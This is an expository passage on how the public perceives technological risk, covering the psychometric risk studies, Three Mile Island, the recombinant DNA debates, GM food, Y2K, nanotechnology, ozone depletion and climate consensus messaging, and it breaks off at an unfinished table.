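Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein then compared different kinds of people in *Rating the Risks* (1979). They gave the same 30 items to 40 League members, 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club called the Active Club, and 15 professional risk assessors. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that a 200 meant twenty times as risky. The averages produced these ranks, with 1 as the riskiest:

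| Item | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The rankings show a gap between experts and the public over nuclear power, but lay groups also disagreed with each other. The Active Club and the League ranked it seven places apart.

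The experts seem to have equated risk with deaths per year. Their scores correlated at 0.92 with the best estimates of annual deaths, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The three lay groups' scores correlated at between 0.50 and 0.62.

League members and students ranked nuclear power first for risk, even though they expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. Their fear came from the number of deaths they thought possible in a bad year. When the psychologists asked how many more people would die if next year were particularly disastrous, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied over 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter implied at least 100,000.

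The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, and the odds against it at about two million to one in a year with 100 reactors running. This did not prove the lay estimates absurd, because the figure left out later deaths from cancer. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, after reviewers found that the study had badly understated the uncertainty of its estimates.

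### From nine scales to two factors

Fear of a catastrophe explained people's views of nuclear power but of few other items. The psychologists therefore had people rate every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it harms them immediately or later, how well those exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, and how far skill can control it. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

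They boiled the answers down by *factor analysis*, which works roughly as follows:

1. Average the ratings over all the people, which leaves a table of 30 items by nine scales.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of scales. Many go together. Risks that the people exposed understand badly, for instance, also tend to be ones that people think science understands badly.
3. Find the weighted sum of the nine scales that captures as much as possible of the variation among the 30 items. This is the first factor.
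4. Find another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left.
5. Look at which scales have the largest weights, and give each factor a name.

If each of the nine scales is adjusted to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 9, and a factor with a variance of λ accounts for λ/9 of it. In the League's ratings, the two factors had variances of 5.30 and 1.91, or 59% and 21% of the total. Two numbers could replace the nine ratings of each item and keep 80% of the variance.

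The calculation produces only weights, so the researchers had to name the factors themselves. They eventually chose *unknown risk* for the factor that rises with new, delayed and poorly understood dangers, and *dread risk* for the one that rises with catastrophic, fatal and gut-wrenching ones. Nuclear power was rated at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation but were rated far more familiar and less dreadful, so radiation itself cannot explain nuclear power's poor ratings.

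Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, *Perception of risk*, made the two-factor map famous. The data only weakly support the conclusion, common in popular accounts, that people fear whatever is unfamiliar. In 1978 the newness of a risk had almost no correlation with how risky people thought it was. In the later study by Fox-Glassman and Weber, better-known risks even scored somewhat higher, probably because everybody understands the dangers of handguns, smoking and police work. Dread predicted perceived risk better than newness did. *Rating the Risks* predicted the scores of League members and students almost perfectly from dread, deadliness and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, but none of the nine scales predicted the experts' scores.

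### How much do the averages hide?

Critics said that these impressive predictions were about technologies, whereas psychology is supposed to be about people. Averaging people's answers makes a relationship look stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ratings of risk and dread share a component whose variance across technologies is 1, and that each person's answer to each question adds random scatter with a variance of 4. The correlation between risk and dread in one person's answers would then be 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. If the researcher averages the answers of 40 people, the variance of the scatter falls to 4/40 and the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. Someone who saw only the averaged result would greatly overestimate how well one person's dread predicts that person's rating of risk.

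Using real data, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg similarly reported that the scales explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual judgments of risk. He also thought that dread might be a result of judging something risky rather than the cause.

The number of factors also depends on what researchers ask about. When McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic had 68 students rate 65 threats to the natural environment on 30 scales, they found five factors instead of two.

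The samples were also small and not random. But the pattern kept reappearing, in countries as different as Norway, Hungary and Korea. In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the original study online with 75 Americans, who were more varied than the League members. The new ranking of perceived risks had a correlation of 0.83 with the old one, and two factors again accounted for most of the variance, at 47% and 37%. But the new participants agreed with one another less than the League members had. Unlike the League members, they also did not want the biggest risk reductions for the items they thought riskiest. They ranked handguns as the greatest risk, for example, but on average rated that level of risk as roughly acceptable.

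These averages may be enough for a regulator deciding where to put a reactor, who mainly needs to know how reactors differ from other things in most people's minds, but they can't show which neighbors will object. This limitation is serious for the question of shared awareness. An average can be high because everyone is somewhat afraid or because half the people are terrified, and these are very different situations for anyone trying to guess what others think.

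A technology's reputation can also change with events. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, surveyed a small sample just before the Chernobyl reactor disaster of April 1986 and repeated the survey afterward. Dread of nuclear power had risen, and so had people's sense that its risks were known. The perceived severity of an accident had fallen, perhaps because the early death toll was lower than people had imagined. By 2013, after more than three decades of experience, nuclear power had dropped from an extreme position on unknown risk to tenth of the 30 items, but it still scored highest on dread.

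### Three Mile Island

These psychometric studies treated the public's perception of a technology as fixed. They did not explain how an accident that killed nobody could damage an industry. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. People living nearby received, on average, less radiation than they would from a chest X-ray.

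Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, set out to explain why such events, minor by the experts' reckoning, can have huge consequences. They borrowed their image from radio. A signal passes through several stations, and each can strengthen or weaken it. Their framework runs from an event to its wider effects, and Three Mile Island fits it well:

1. **An event occurs**, and people learn of it almost entirely from others. Nobody could see or smell the radiation.
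2. **Stations pass on the signal.** Company spokesmen, regulators, scientists and hundreds of reporters gave conflicting accounts. Officials disagreed in public over whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, which it could not. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, had opened 12 days earlier.
3. **People interpret it and act.** The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left, many times the number his advice covered.
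4. **Secondary effects follow.** Regulators temporarily shut other reactors of the same make and demanded costly changes, and the undamaged reactor next door did not run again until 1985.
5. **The effects spread outward**, from the plant to its owner, to the whole industry and to trust in other technologies. Polls had usually found more Americans for building new reactors than against. By the early 1980s the opponents were ahead.

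The accident at Three Mile Island probably reinforced a decline that economics had started. Utilities were already struggling with rising costs and slower growth in demand, and reactor orders had collapsed before the accident. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

The accident showed that operators could misunderstand a reactor for hours and that officials could not agree on what was happening inside it. Someone who became more worried after learning this was not necessarily making a mistake, but the word "amplification" suggests that the experts' estimate is the true signal and everything added to it is noise. The framework is also so flexible that almost any outcome fits it, since a strong reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. It is more useful as a list of places to look than as a testable theory. It does direct attention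 to weak reactions, such as the public's long calm about road deaths.

### Asilomar and Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique they called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to postpone the most worrying types of experiment until they had discussed the hazards.

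Researchers seem to have complied, although a laboratory that ignored the request might have beaten its rivals to a discovery. This was close to a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The rule was clear, it went against each scientist's interest, and in a small field everyone knew that everyone else had read the letter.

In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that depended on an experiment's risk. Harmless experiments could go ahead on an ordinary bench, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. A few experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976.

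Ordinary people learned of Asilomar from the newspapers. About sixteen reporters attended on condition that they file nothing until the meeting was over. Early coverage praised the scientists for their restraint, but the public learned of a frightening possibility at the same time as it learned that specialists had dealt with it. Speculation about escaped microbes spread, and some biologists regretted having raised the subject.

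In 1976 Harvard proposed to build a laboratory for moderately hazardous recombinant DNA work in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held packed public hearings at which professors contradicted one another. The city council imposed a moratorium on the work. The city then appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and a businessman who sold heating oil.

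The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony, visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which scientists from the two sides questioned each other. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The board insisted that such decisions should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment." In February the council made the recommendations law, extending the rules to laboratories that took no federal money and so were not bound by the federal guidelines.

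Its decision was close to the one the biologists had reached at Asilomar, so the practical gain in safety was modest. The board's gain in understanding is clearer. In four months, eight people with no background in the field learned enough to question its leading scientists and agree on a judgment, which is strong evidence against the claim that the subject was beyond them. But a city of about 100,000 could not all take the same course, and most residents could only decide whether to trust the neighbors who had. They at least knew that the hearings had been open and that some of their neighbors had studied the question, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had given the public no representatives of its own to trust.

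The feared epidemic never came, and the government relaxed its guidelines starting in the late 1970s. Both groups had concentrated on one hazard, the escape of a dangerous microbe. The organizers of Asilomar had deliberately kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and the city had asked its board only about health and safety. Neither group had the job of examining the wider transition, including how gene splicing might change medicine, farming or the food supply.

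## Genetically modified food, the Y2K bug and nanotechnology, 1990–2015

In the mid-1990s, about twenty years after the Cambridge hearings on gene splicing, food from genetically modified (GM) crops reached European shops. Biologists had altered these plants' genes in the laboratory, for instance so that farmers could spray weedkiller without harming the crop. Most scientists thought the food was safe, but most Europeans came to reject it. In the same decade, programmers warned that many computers would fail on January 1, 2000, and almost everyone heard the warning. Soon afterward, governments began inviting the public to discuss nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter, but hardly anyone took part.

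### Europe turns against GM food

British shops sold GM tomato paste and cheese in the mid-1990s with little controversy, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. Concern grew after American and Canadian soybeans began to arrive with GM and conventional beans mixed together, so shoppers could not choose between them. Around the same time, the public lost much of its trust in official assurances about food. British ministers had spent years saying that beef was safe despite BSE, or "mad cow disease", but in March 1996 they admitted that it had probably given people a fatal brain disease. In 1998 and 1999 scientists argued in public over the safety of GM potatoes, and activists attacked the fields where the government was testing GM crops.

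The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* tracks opinion across five of its Eurobarometer surveys. The table shows the share of people who agreed that GM food should be encouraged, excluding those with no opinion.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
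| Greece | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Austria | 22% | 26% | 33% | 24% | 23% |

Between 1996 and 2010, support for GM food fell in 14 of the 15 countries that were in the European Union in 1996, though by only one point in Denmark. But it rose in eight of the 15 between 1999 and 2002. By 2010, with undecided people included in the total, 23% of Europeans were for GM food and 61% were against it. Only 18% had never heard of it.

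Support was mostly lower in countries that had banned GM crops than in those that grew them. Governments may have followed public opinion, but a ban also gives people reason to think something is wrong with the crop.

Supermarkets acted faster than governments. The Iceland chain removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and within about a year its main British rivals had promised to do the same. Granovetter's threshold model fits these companies better than their shoppers. No chain wanted to be the last selling GM food, so a few dozen managers could remove it from shops across the country without most customers doing anything.

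### "GM Nation?"

In 2003, before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially, the British government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?". *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the official evaluators, describes the debate. Over six weeks that summer, an estimated 20,000 people attended more than 600 meetings, most of them arranged by local voluntary organizations. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a feedback form, on paper or online.

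People returned 36,557 forms. The campaign site GMWatch reproduced the official analysis in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). Of the respondents, 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, and only 8% were happy to eat GM food.

These people had chosen to take part. About 60% of them were between 35 and 64, compared with 39% of the population, and 22% lived in the South West of England, which had 8% of the population. More than a quarter had already been to a meeting about GM. Age and region can't explain the result, though, because every group in the analysis was broadly negative. The participants differed from other people mainly in caring more about GM food.

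To find out what everybody else thought, the evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to interview a representative sample of 1,363 people straight after the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that only 36% opposed GM food, while 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Among those who returned forms, 93% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, as did 85% of the sample. But 56% of the sample thought GM crops could benefit developing countries, compared with 13% of those who returned forms. Most of the wider public shared the activists' doubts about health, but most did not oppose GM food. Nick Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, made much the same point in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

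GM food also ranked low in the MORI survey, even at the end of a summer of publicity. Only 21% of people called it very important to them, compared with 53% for radioactive waste and 87% for their own health. People could give every item the top score, so rating GM food highly didn't require them to rate anything else lower.

The biotechnology industry's trade body went further than the evaluators. According to Açık Radyo's *GM crops?*, it claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, and the debate's chairman denied this. The organizers had checked a random sample of 200 forms for copied answers and found only three people who used identical text. This rules out mass copying, but campaigners could still have urged their members to take part.

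The organizers had planned their own check, for which they recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the issue and divided them into ten groups. Each group met twice, and in the two weeks between meetings participants read about GM crops and kept diaries. As they learned more, they became more convinced of the medical benefits but also more worried about the risks, and on balance their attitudes hardened. Many scientists had expected information to have the opposite effect. However, 77 people are too few to represent a country, and there was no comparison group that did no reading.

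Rowe and colleagues found that the debate had no obvious influence on later policy. In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize with conditions, and the manufacturer withdrew it within weeks.

### Did people object because they knew too little?

Americans had been eating GM corn and soybeans for almost two decades, mostly without labels, when the Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015) compared their opinions with those of scientists. Pew had surveyed 2,002 adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Among the scientists, 88% said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. That gap was the widest of the 13 issues in the study, which included whether human activity causes climate change. The association's members come from all disciplines, so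 many of the scientists had no special knowledge of genetics or nutrition, but the specialists broadly agreed with them. Collins's *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?* cites a report by the US National Academies that found no persuasive evidence that GM crops had caused health problems.

One explanation of such a gap is that people object to a technology because they don't understand it, and would accept it if they did. Critics call this the *deficit model*. If it is right, surveys should show that people who know more science are more favorable to the technology.

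Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested the link between science knowledge and attitudes in 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys included true-or-false quizzes, with statements such as "ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do." For each survey, the researchers calculated how strongly quiz scores predicted attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education. They expressed the link in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. A link of 0.10 means that someone who scores one standard deviation higher on the quiz is, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation more favorable.

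| Knowledge of | Attitude toward | Size of the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All types | All subjects | 0.08 |
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | GM food | about 0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | GM food | about 0.07 |

The last two figures are sums of coefficients from the statistical model of Allum and colleagues, who treat the first of the two as practically zero. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people's attitudes. So knowledge matters a little, and relevant knowledge matters more, but most opponents of GM food would still oppose it even if everyone could pass the quiz.

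*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) later found much the same for science in general, using a 2018 survey of 149,000 people in 144 countries. The link between knowledge and attitudes was 0.158, and it was positive everywhere except Morocco. However, the knowledge quiz was very easy, with one of its three items asking whether people had ever heard of a vaccine, and none of the attitude questions concerned a disputed technology. An earlier British study, *Science in society* (Sturgis and Allum, 2004), had also concluded that knowledge clearly matters but interacts with other influences in complicated ways.

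None of these surveys shows whether knowledge or attitude came first. People who like science probably read more about it, which would produce a positive link even if learning changed nobody's mind. Experiments are better evidence. The review *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* describes auctions of supposedly GM products held in the United States, Britain and France in 2003. In many cases, people became more favorable after reading about benefits, but those who already disliked GM food were less willing to accept the new information. They may also have felt they didn't need it. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* found that people with strong views on GM food, for or against, rated their own understanding higher than people in the middle did.

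The sociologist Brian Wynne had a deeper objection to the deficit model. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive cesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Government scientists told farmers that the contamination would pass within weeks, based on how cesium behaves in clay, which binds it. But the hills were acidic peat, where grass kept taking up the cesium, and some restrictions lasted for decades. The farmers knew their land and their sheep, but the experts seldom asked them. Wynne concluded that people who doubt scientific advice are often judging the institution that gives it by its record, its motives and its willingness to admit uncertainty, which they can do sensibly without knowing any physics.

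His argument fits GM food well. After BSE, people who distrusted ministers on food safety had learned from experience. People also objected to things that safety tests do not measure. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, interviewers described two ways of adding a gene to apple trees so that they would resist disease and need less pesticide. Support was 33% when the gene came from another species, such as a bacterium or an animal, and 55% when it came from a wild apple, a distinction that people who merely feared the word "gene" would not have made.

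But Wynne's case doesn't show that the public was right about GM food, and many people didn't know what scientists thought about it. Collins reports that Americans saw scientists as divided, and the Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food* (2015) found that they tended to doubt whether scientists understood its effects on health. Many people who disagreed with the experts therefore didn't realize that they did, and more biology lessons would not correct that mistake.

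### The Y2K bug

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits. A program could work out that someone born in 1965 was 34 in 1999 by subtracting 65 from 99. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 0 and get –65. It might then stop, reject the record or carry on with a wrong answer. Specialists had known about this for decades, but few managers paid attention until well after the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade magazine *Computerworld* in 1993.

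In the late 1990s the US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the Y2K bug, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. The research firm Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. President Clinton appointed a council, led by John Koskinen, that set up a toll-free information line and encouraged towns to hold public meetings with their banks and power companies. The British government sent a booklet to every household. The American Red Cross advised families to store food and water.

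Fear of the Y2K bug declined as 2000 approached. In December 1998, about a third of Americans told Gallup that they expected major problems, but a year later fewer than one in ten did. By then they had heard more about the bug, and much of the news was about repairs that had worked. Concern can therefore fall because people are better informed, even without the boredom that Downs's issue-attention cycle describes.

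Y2K also came close to passing the fifth test, at least among companies. A bank that had fixed its own computers could still fail if its telephone company or its customers had not fixed theirs. Firms therefore sent one another questionnaires and demanded written assurances, and American regulators made listed companies report their progress to investors. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that limited firms' liability for sharing such information. Each manager soon knew that other managers were working on the problem and expected him to do the same. The government also worried that shared expectations could cause a bank run. People who thought their neighbors would empty their bank accounts in December had reason to go first, so the Federal Reserve arranged for an extra $50 billion in cash.

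The Y2K bug caused little disruption on January 1, 2000. Most failures were minor, but some were serious. American intelligence officials temporarily could not process images from some spy satellites. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome.

People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. The economist John Quiggin thinks the danger was exaggerated. Countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States, as did many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries, yet few of them had serious trouble. He argues that it would often have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led Y2K work for the accounting firm Deloitte, answers that his teams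 found real errors in important systems and corrected them in time. Countries that started late also depended less on old custom-made software, and they benefited from corrections that manufacturers had already made.

Comparing countries can't settle whether the Y2K repairs were necessary, because their computers differed. The small businesses Quiggin describes are better evidence, since they had the same suppliers as their better-prepared neighbors. Their experience suggests that checking every office computer in advance was wasteful. It is much weaker evidence about the large, old systems that ran banks and government payments, because errors there could spread and hardly any of those systems were left unrepaired for comparison. Repairing them was probably worthwhile, though the predictions of social collapse were probably wrong from the start.

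The public had learned about a hazard with a known cause and date. Someone could follow all the advice about Y2K without ever asking whether society was wise to depend so heavily on computers.

### Nanotechnology

After the quarrel over GM food, scientific institutions wanted to consult the public about the next technology before people made up their minds. A 2003 US law that funded nanotechnology research also called for public discussion, including citizens' panels. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended an early public dialogue. The next year, a "NanoJury" of ordinary residents met in the north of England.

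Much of the public had not heard of nanotechnology. A survey for the two British academies found that 29% of people had heard of it. In the United States, the pollster Peter Hart found that 42% of adults had heard nothing at all about it in 2006, 49% in 2008 and 37% in 2009. The European Commission's 2010 survey found that 45% of Europeans had heard of nanotechnology, while 82% had heard of GM food.

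As in the earlier studies of risk perception, unfamiliarity alone did not make people afraid of nanotechnology. Terre Satterfield and her colleagues combined 22 surveys in 2009 and found that three times as many people expected the benefits to exceed the risks as expected the reverse, though 44% were unsure.

A comparison with the other two cases suggests what nanotechnology lacked.

| | GM food in Europe | Y2K | Nanotechnology |
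| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victims | None confirmed | None before the date | None confirmed |
| Deadline | None | January 1, 2000 | None |
| Organized opponents | Large environmental groups and organic farmers | Nobody defended the bug | A few small groups |
| Visible product | Food in the kitchen, often with a label | Bank cards, bills and payrolls | Sunscreens and socks, seldom with a label |

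GM food and Y2K both became famous without confirmed victims, although Europeans already knew of the victims of BSE, a separate food-safety failure. GM food had opponents and was something people ate, while Y2K had a fixed date. Nanotechnology came nearest to a focusing event in 2006, when about 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The manufacturer recalled the spray, and investigators then found that it contained no nanoparticles. Nanotechnology had no confirmed victims, organized opposition on that scale, or fixed date, and even well-funded efforts to draw public attention to it had little effect. Three cases are too few to show which missing element mattered most.

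Because most people knew little about nanotechnology, researchers could watch them form opinions almost from scratch. In an experiment published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009, Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested *cultural cognition*, the theory that people tend to accept beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. They first measured the values of about 1,850 Americans on two scales, one from support for social hierarchy to support for equality and the other from individualism to concern for the community. Some participants then read only a brief definition of nanotechnology. Others also read two balanced paragraphs, one on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks.

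Among people who read only the definition, an estimated 61% thought the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh the risks, whether they favored hierarchy and individualism or equality and community. Among those who read the balanced paragraphs, the estimates were 86% for the first group and 23% for the second. In Kahan's explanation, people who prize private enterprise took the benefits seriously, while people who distrust commerce noticed the risks.

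The experiment directly challenges the deficit model, because the same accurate information moved people in opposite directions. It also casts doubt on the links between knowledge and attitudes in surveys. Participants who already knew about nanotechnology were more favorable to it, but they were also less worried about unrelated dangers such as mad cow disease, which their knowledge of nanotechnology could not explain. They had probably learned about nanotechnology because they liked technology. The size of the split is less certain, since the percentages are a statistical model's estimates for people with clear-cut values after one short reading. Outside the experiment, few people read even two paragraphs on the subject, and no prominent politician or large campaign urged them to support or oppose the technology.

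## The ozone layer and climate change, 1974–2026

Prominent people took opposing sides on climate change, as they had not on nanotechnology, and Americans divided over it. Yet a few years earlier, the similar danger of ozone depletion had led to a consumer revolt, a national ban and a treaty with far less division. CFCs and greenhouse gases were both invisible products of everyday life that changed the whole atmosphere, and in both cases the public had to rely on scientists to know about the danger.

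### Spray cans and the ozone hole

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers put these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they reacted with almost nothing. For the same reason, CFCs lasted long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the light would break them apart and free their chlorine, which would attack ozone in two steps:

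Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), passes it to a single oxygen atom, and can then react with ozone again. One chlorine atom could therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, and more people would get skin cancer.

American shoppers reacted before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. By the usual estimate, they had cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before the federal government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The recession of 1974–75 may explain some of the drop. Companies saw the public's mood, though, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs. The reaction was mostly American and concerned only sprays. Refrigerators, foam and industrial cleaning used more CFCs every year, and by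 the mid-1980s world production was climbing back toward its 1974 level.

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% in roughly a decade. Satellite maps soon showed the loss as a colored patch over the pole, and people began to call it a hole. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. Governments later strengthened the treaty to phase out CFCs completely, every country joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

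In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar assumes that most people know little science and asks why the ozone hole still produced some understanding and concern when climate change did not. He argues that ozone came with metaphors people already knew. Anyone who had watched science fiction could picture a shield with a hole in it and deadly rays coming through. The rays also threatened people's own skin at the beach that summer. The greenhouse effect called to mind a pleasant place and offered no comparable picture of danger.

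The image of a hole in the ozone layer was so memorable that people mistakenly used it to explain climate change. Meira Cartea (2016) reports in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* that eight in ten Spaniards thought the ozone hole was the key physical cause of climate change. According to Mètode's presentation of the article, the popular explanation is that extra sunlight enters through the hole and heats the planet. Scientists never said this, and Open University course material points out that news reports didn't either, so people seem to have combined the two stories themselves.

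Ungar's account fits the 1980s better than the 1970s. Shoppers gave up sprays a decade before anyone had heard of an ozone hole, so the hole can't have persuaded them, although the idea of a shield may have. A rough idea of the danger was enough because most people had to do very little. Shoppers could switch to a roll-on deodorant, which cost no more than a spray, without understanding chlorine chemistry. The treaty required even less of the public, because a small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had come to accept international limits, and substitutes were feasible.

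Politicians also mattered, because conservative voters who looked to party leaders for guidance found no reason to doubt the ozone hole. In 1987 American newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. He was ridiculed, and President Reagan backed the treaty. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher also backed it, after her government had long resisted strict controls.

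### Wide belief, low rank

On June 23, 1988, during a severe heat wave and drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a natural variation. Newspapers put the story on their front pages. George H. W. Bush, who was running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect." But coal, oil and gas supplied most of the world's energy, and replacing them was much harder than switching from aerosol sprays to roll-on deodorant. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, while global emissions kept rising.

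Most people now accept that the danger is real. The 2024 study *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* asked people in 63 countries to rate the accuracy of statements such as "climate change is a global emergency" from 0 to 100, and the average was 85.7. Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024) treats this number as the share of people who believe in climate change, but it is an average rating, which a population of mildly convinced people could also produce. The next table lists it with figures for the other four tests.

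| Test | Result | Place and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have people heard of it? | About 60% of adults, and over 90% in the richest regions | Worldwide, 2007–08 |
| Do they believe it? | Average rating of 85.7 out of 100 | 63 countries, 2022–23 |
| Does it worry them? | 66% at least somewhat worried | United States, 2021 |
| | 77% concerned | Britain, 2023 |
| Do they rank it high? | 37% call it a top priority, 17th of 21 issues | United States, 2023 |
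| Do they expect others to act? | 69% would give 1% of their income, but people expect 43% of others to | 125 countries, 2021–22 |

The low rank doesn't mean Americans were indifferent. As Yeager and his co-authors showed, a question about the country's problems today misses concern about the world's future problems. But the Pew Research Center, which produced the ranking, had included climate change in its list of issues, so respondents could not simply have forgotten it. They could also rate any number of issues a top priority, and most did not choose climate change.

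Concern has also moved with the economy. Our World in Data reports that 82% of people in Britain were concerned about global warming in 2005–06, but only about 60% were in the early 2010s, after the financial crisis. Nearly every member of Parliament had voted for the Climate Change Act in 2008, so party conflict can't explain much of the decline. The pattern resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, except that concern later returned to its earlier level.

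### What scientists agree on

In 2013 John Cook and his colleagues examined the abstracts of almost 12,000 climate papers. Among those that took a position on the cause of global warming, 97% attributed it to human activity. Americans at the time thought, on average, that only about two-thirds of climate scientists agreed. Researchers call this difference the *consensus gap*. It is a misjudgment of what experts think, similar to the misjudgments people make about their neighbors' views.

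Would closing the gap change anything else? Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed that it would, through a chain of effects:

1. People learn that 97% of climate scientists agree, and raise their own estimate of the agreement.
2. The higher estimate strengthens their belief that climate change is happening and that people cause it, and makes them more worried.
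3. Stronger belief and greater worry increase their support for public action.

They tested this *gateway belief model* on 1,104 Americans, most of whom saw some version of the 97% figure. Estimates of the consensus rose by about 13 percentage points. Beliefs about climate change and support for action, which came later in the chain, changed much less. Dan Kahan, who had led the nanotechnology experiment, reanalyzed the data in 2017 and argued that they had hardly changed, because people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group on either. Van der Linden and his co-authors replied that the control group, with little more than 100 people, was too small to show such differences. In 2019 they reported small changes all along the chain in a new sample of more than 6,000 Americans.

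A test in 27 countries, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, largely settled how large the effects are. Bojana Većkalov and an international team that included van der Linden ran it online with 10,527 people. The table gives each effect in standard deviations and, assuming that answers follow a bell curve, as the chance that a randomly chosen person who read the message would score higher than one who didn't. That chance would be 50% if the message had no effect.

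| Link in the chain | Effect of the 97% message | Chance that a reader scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
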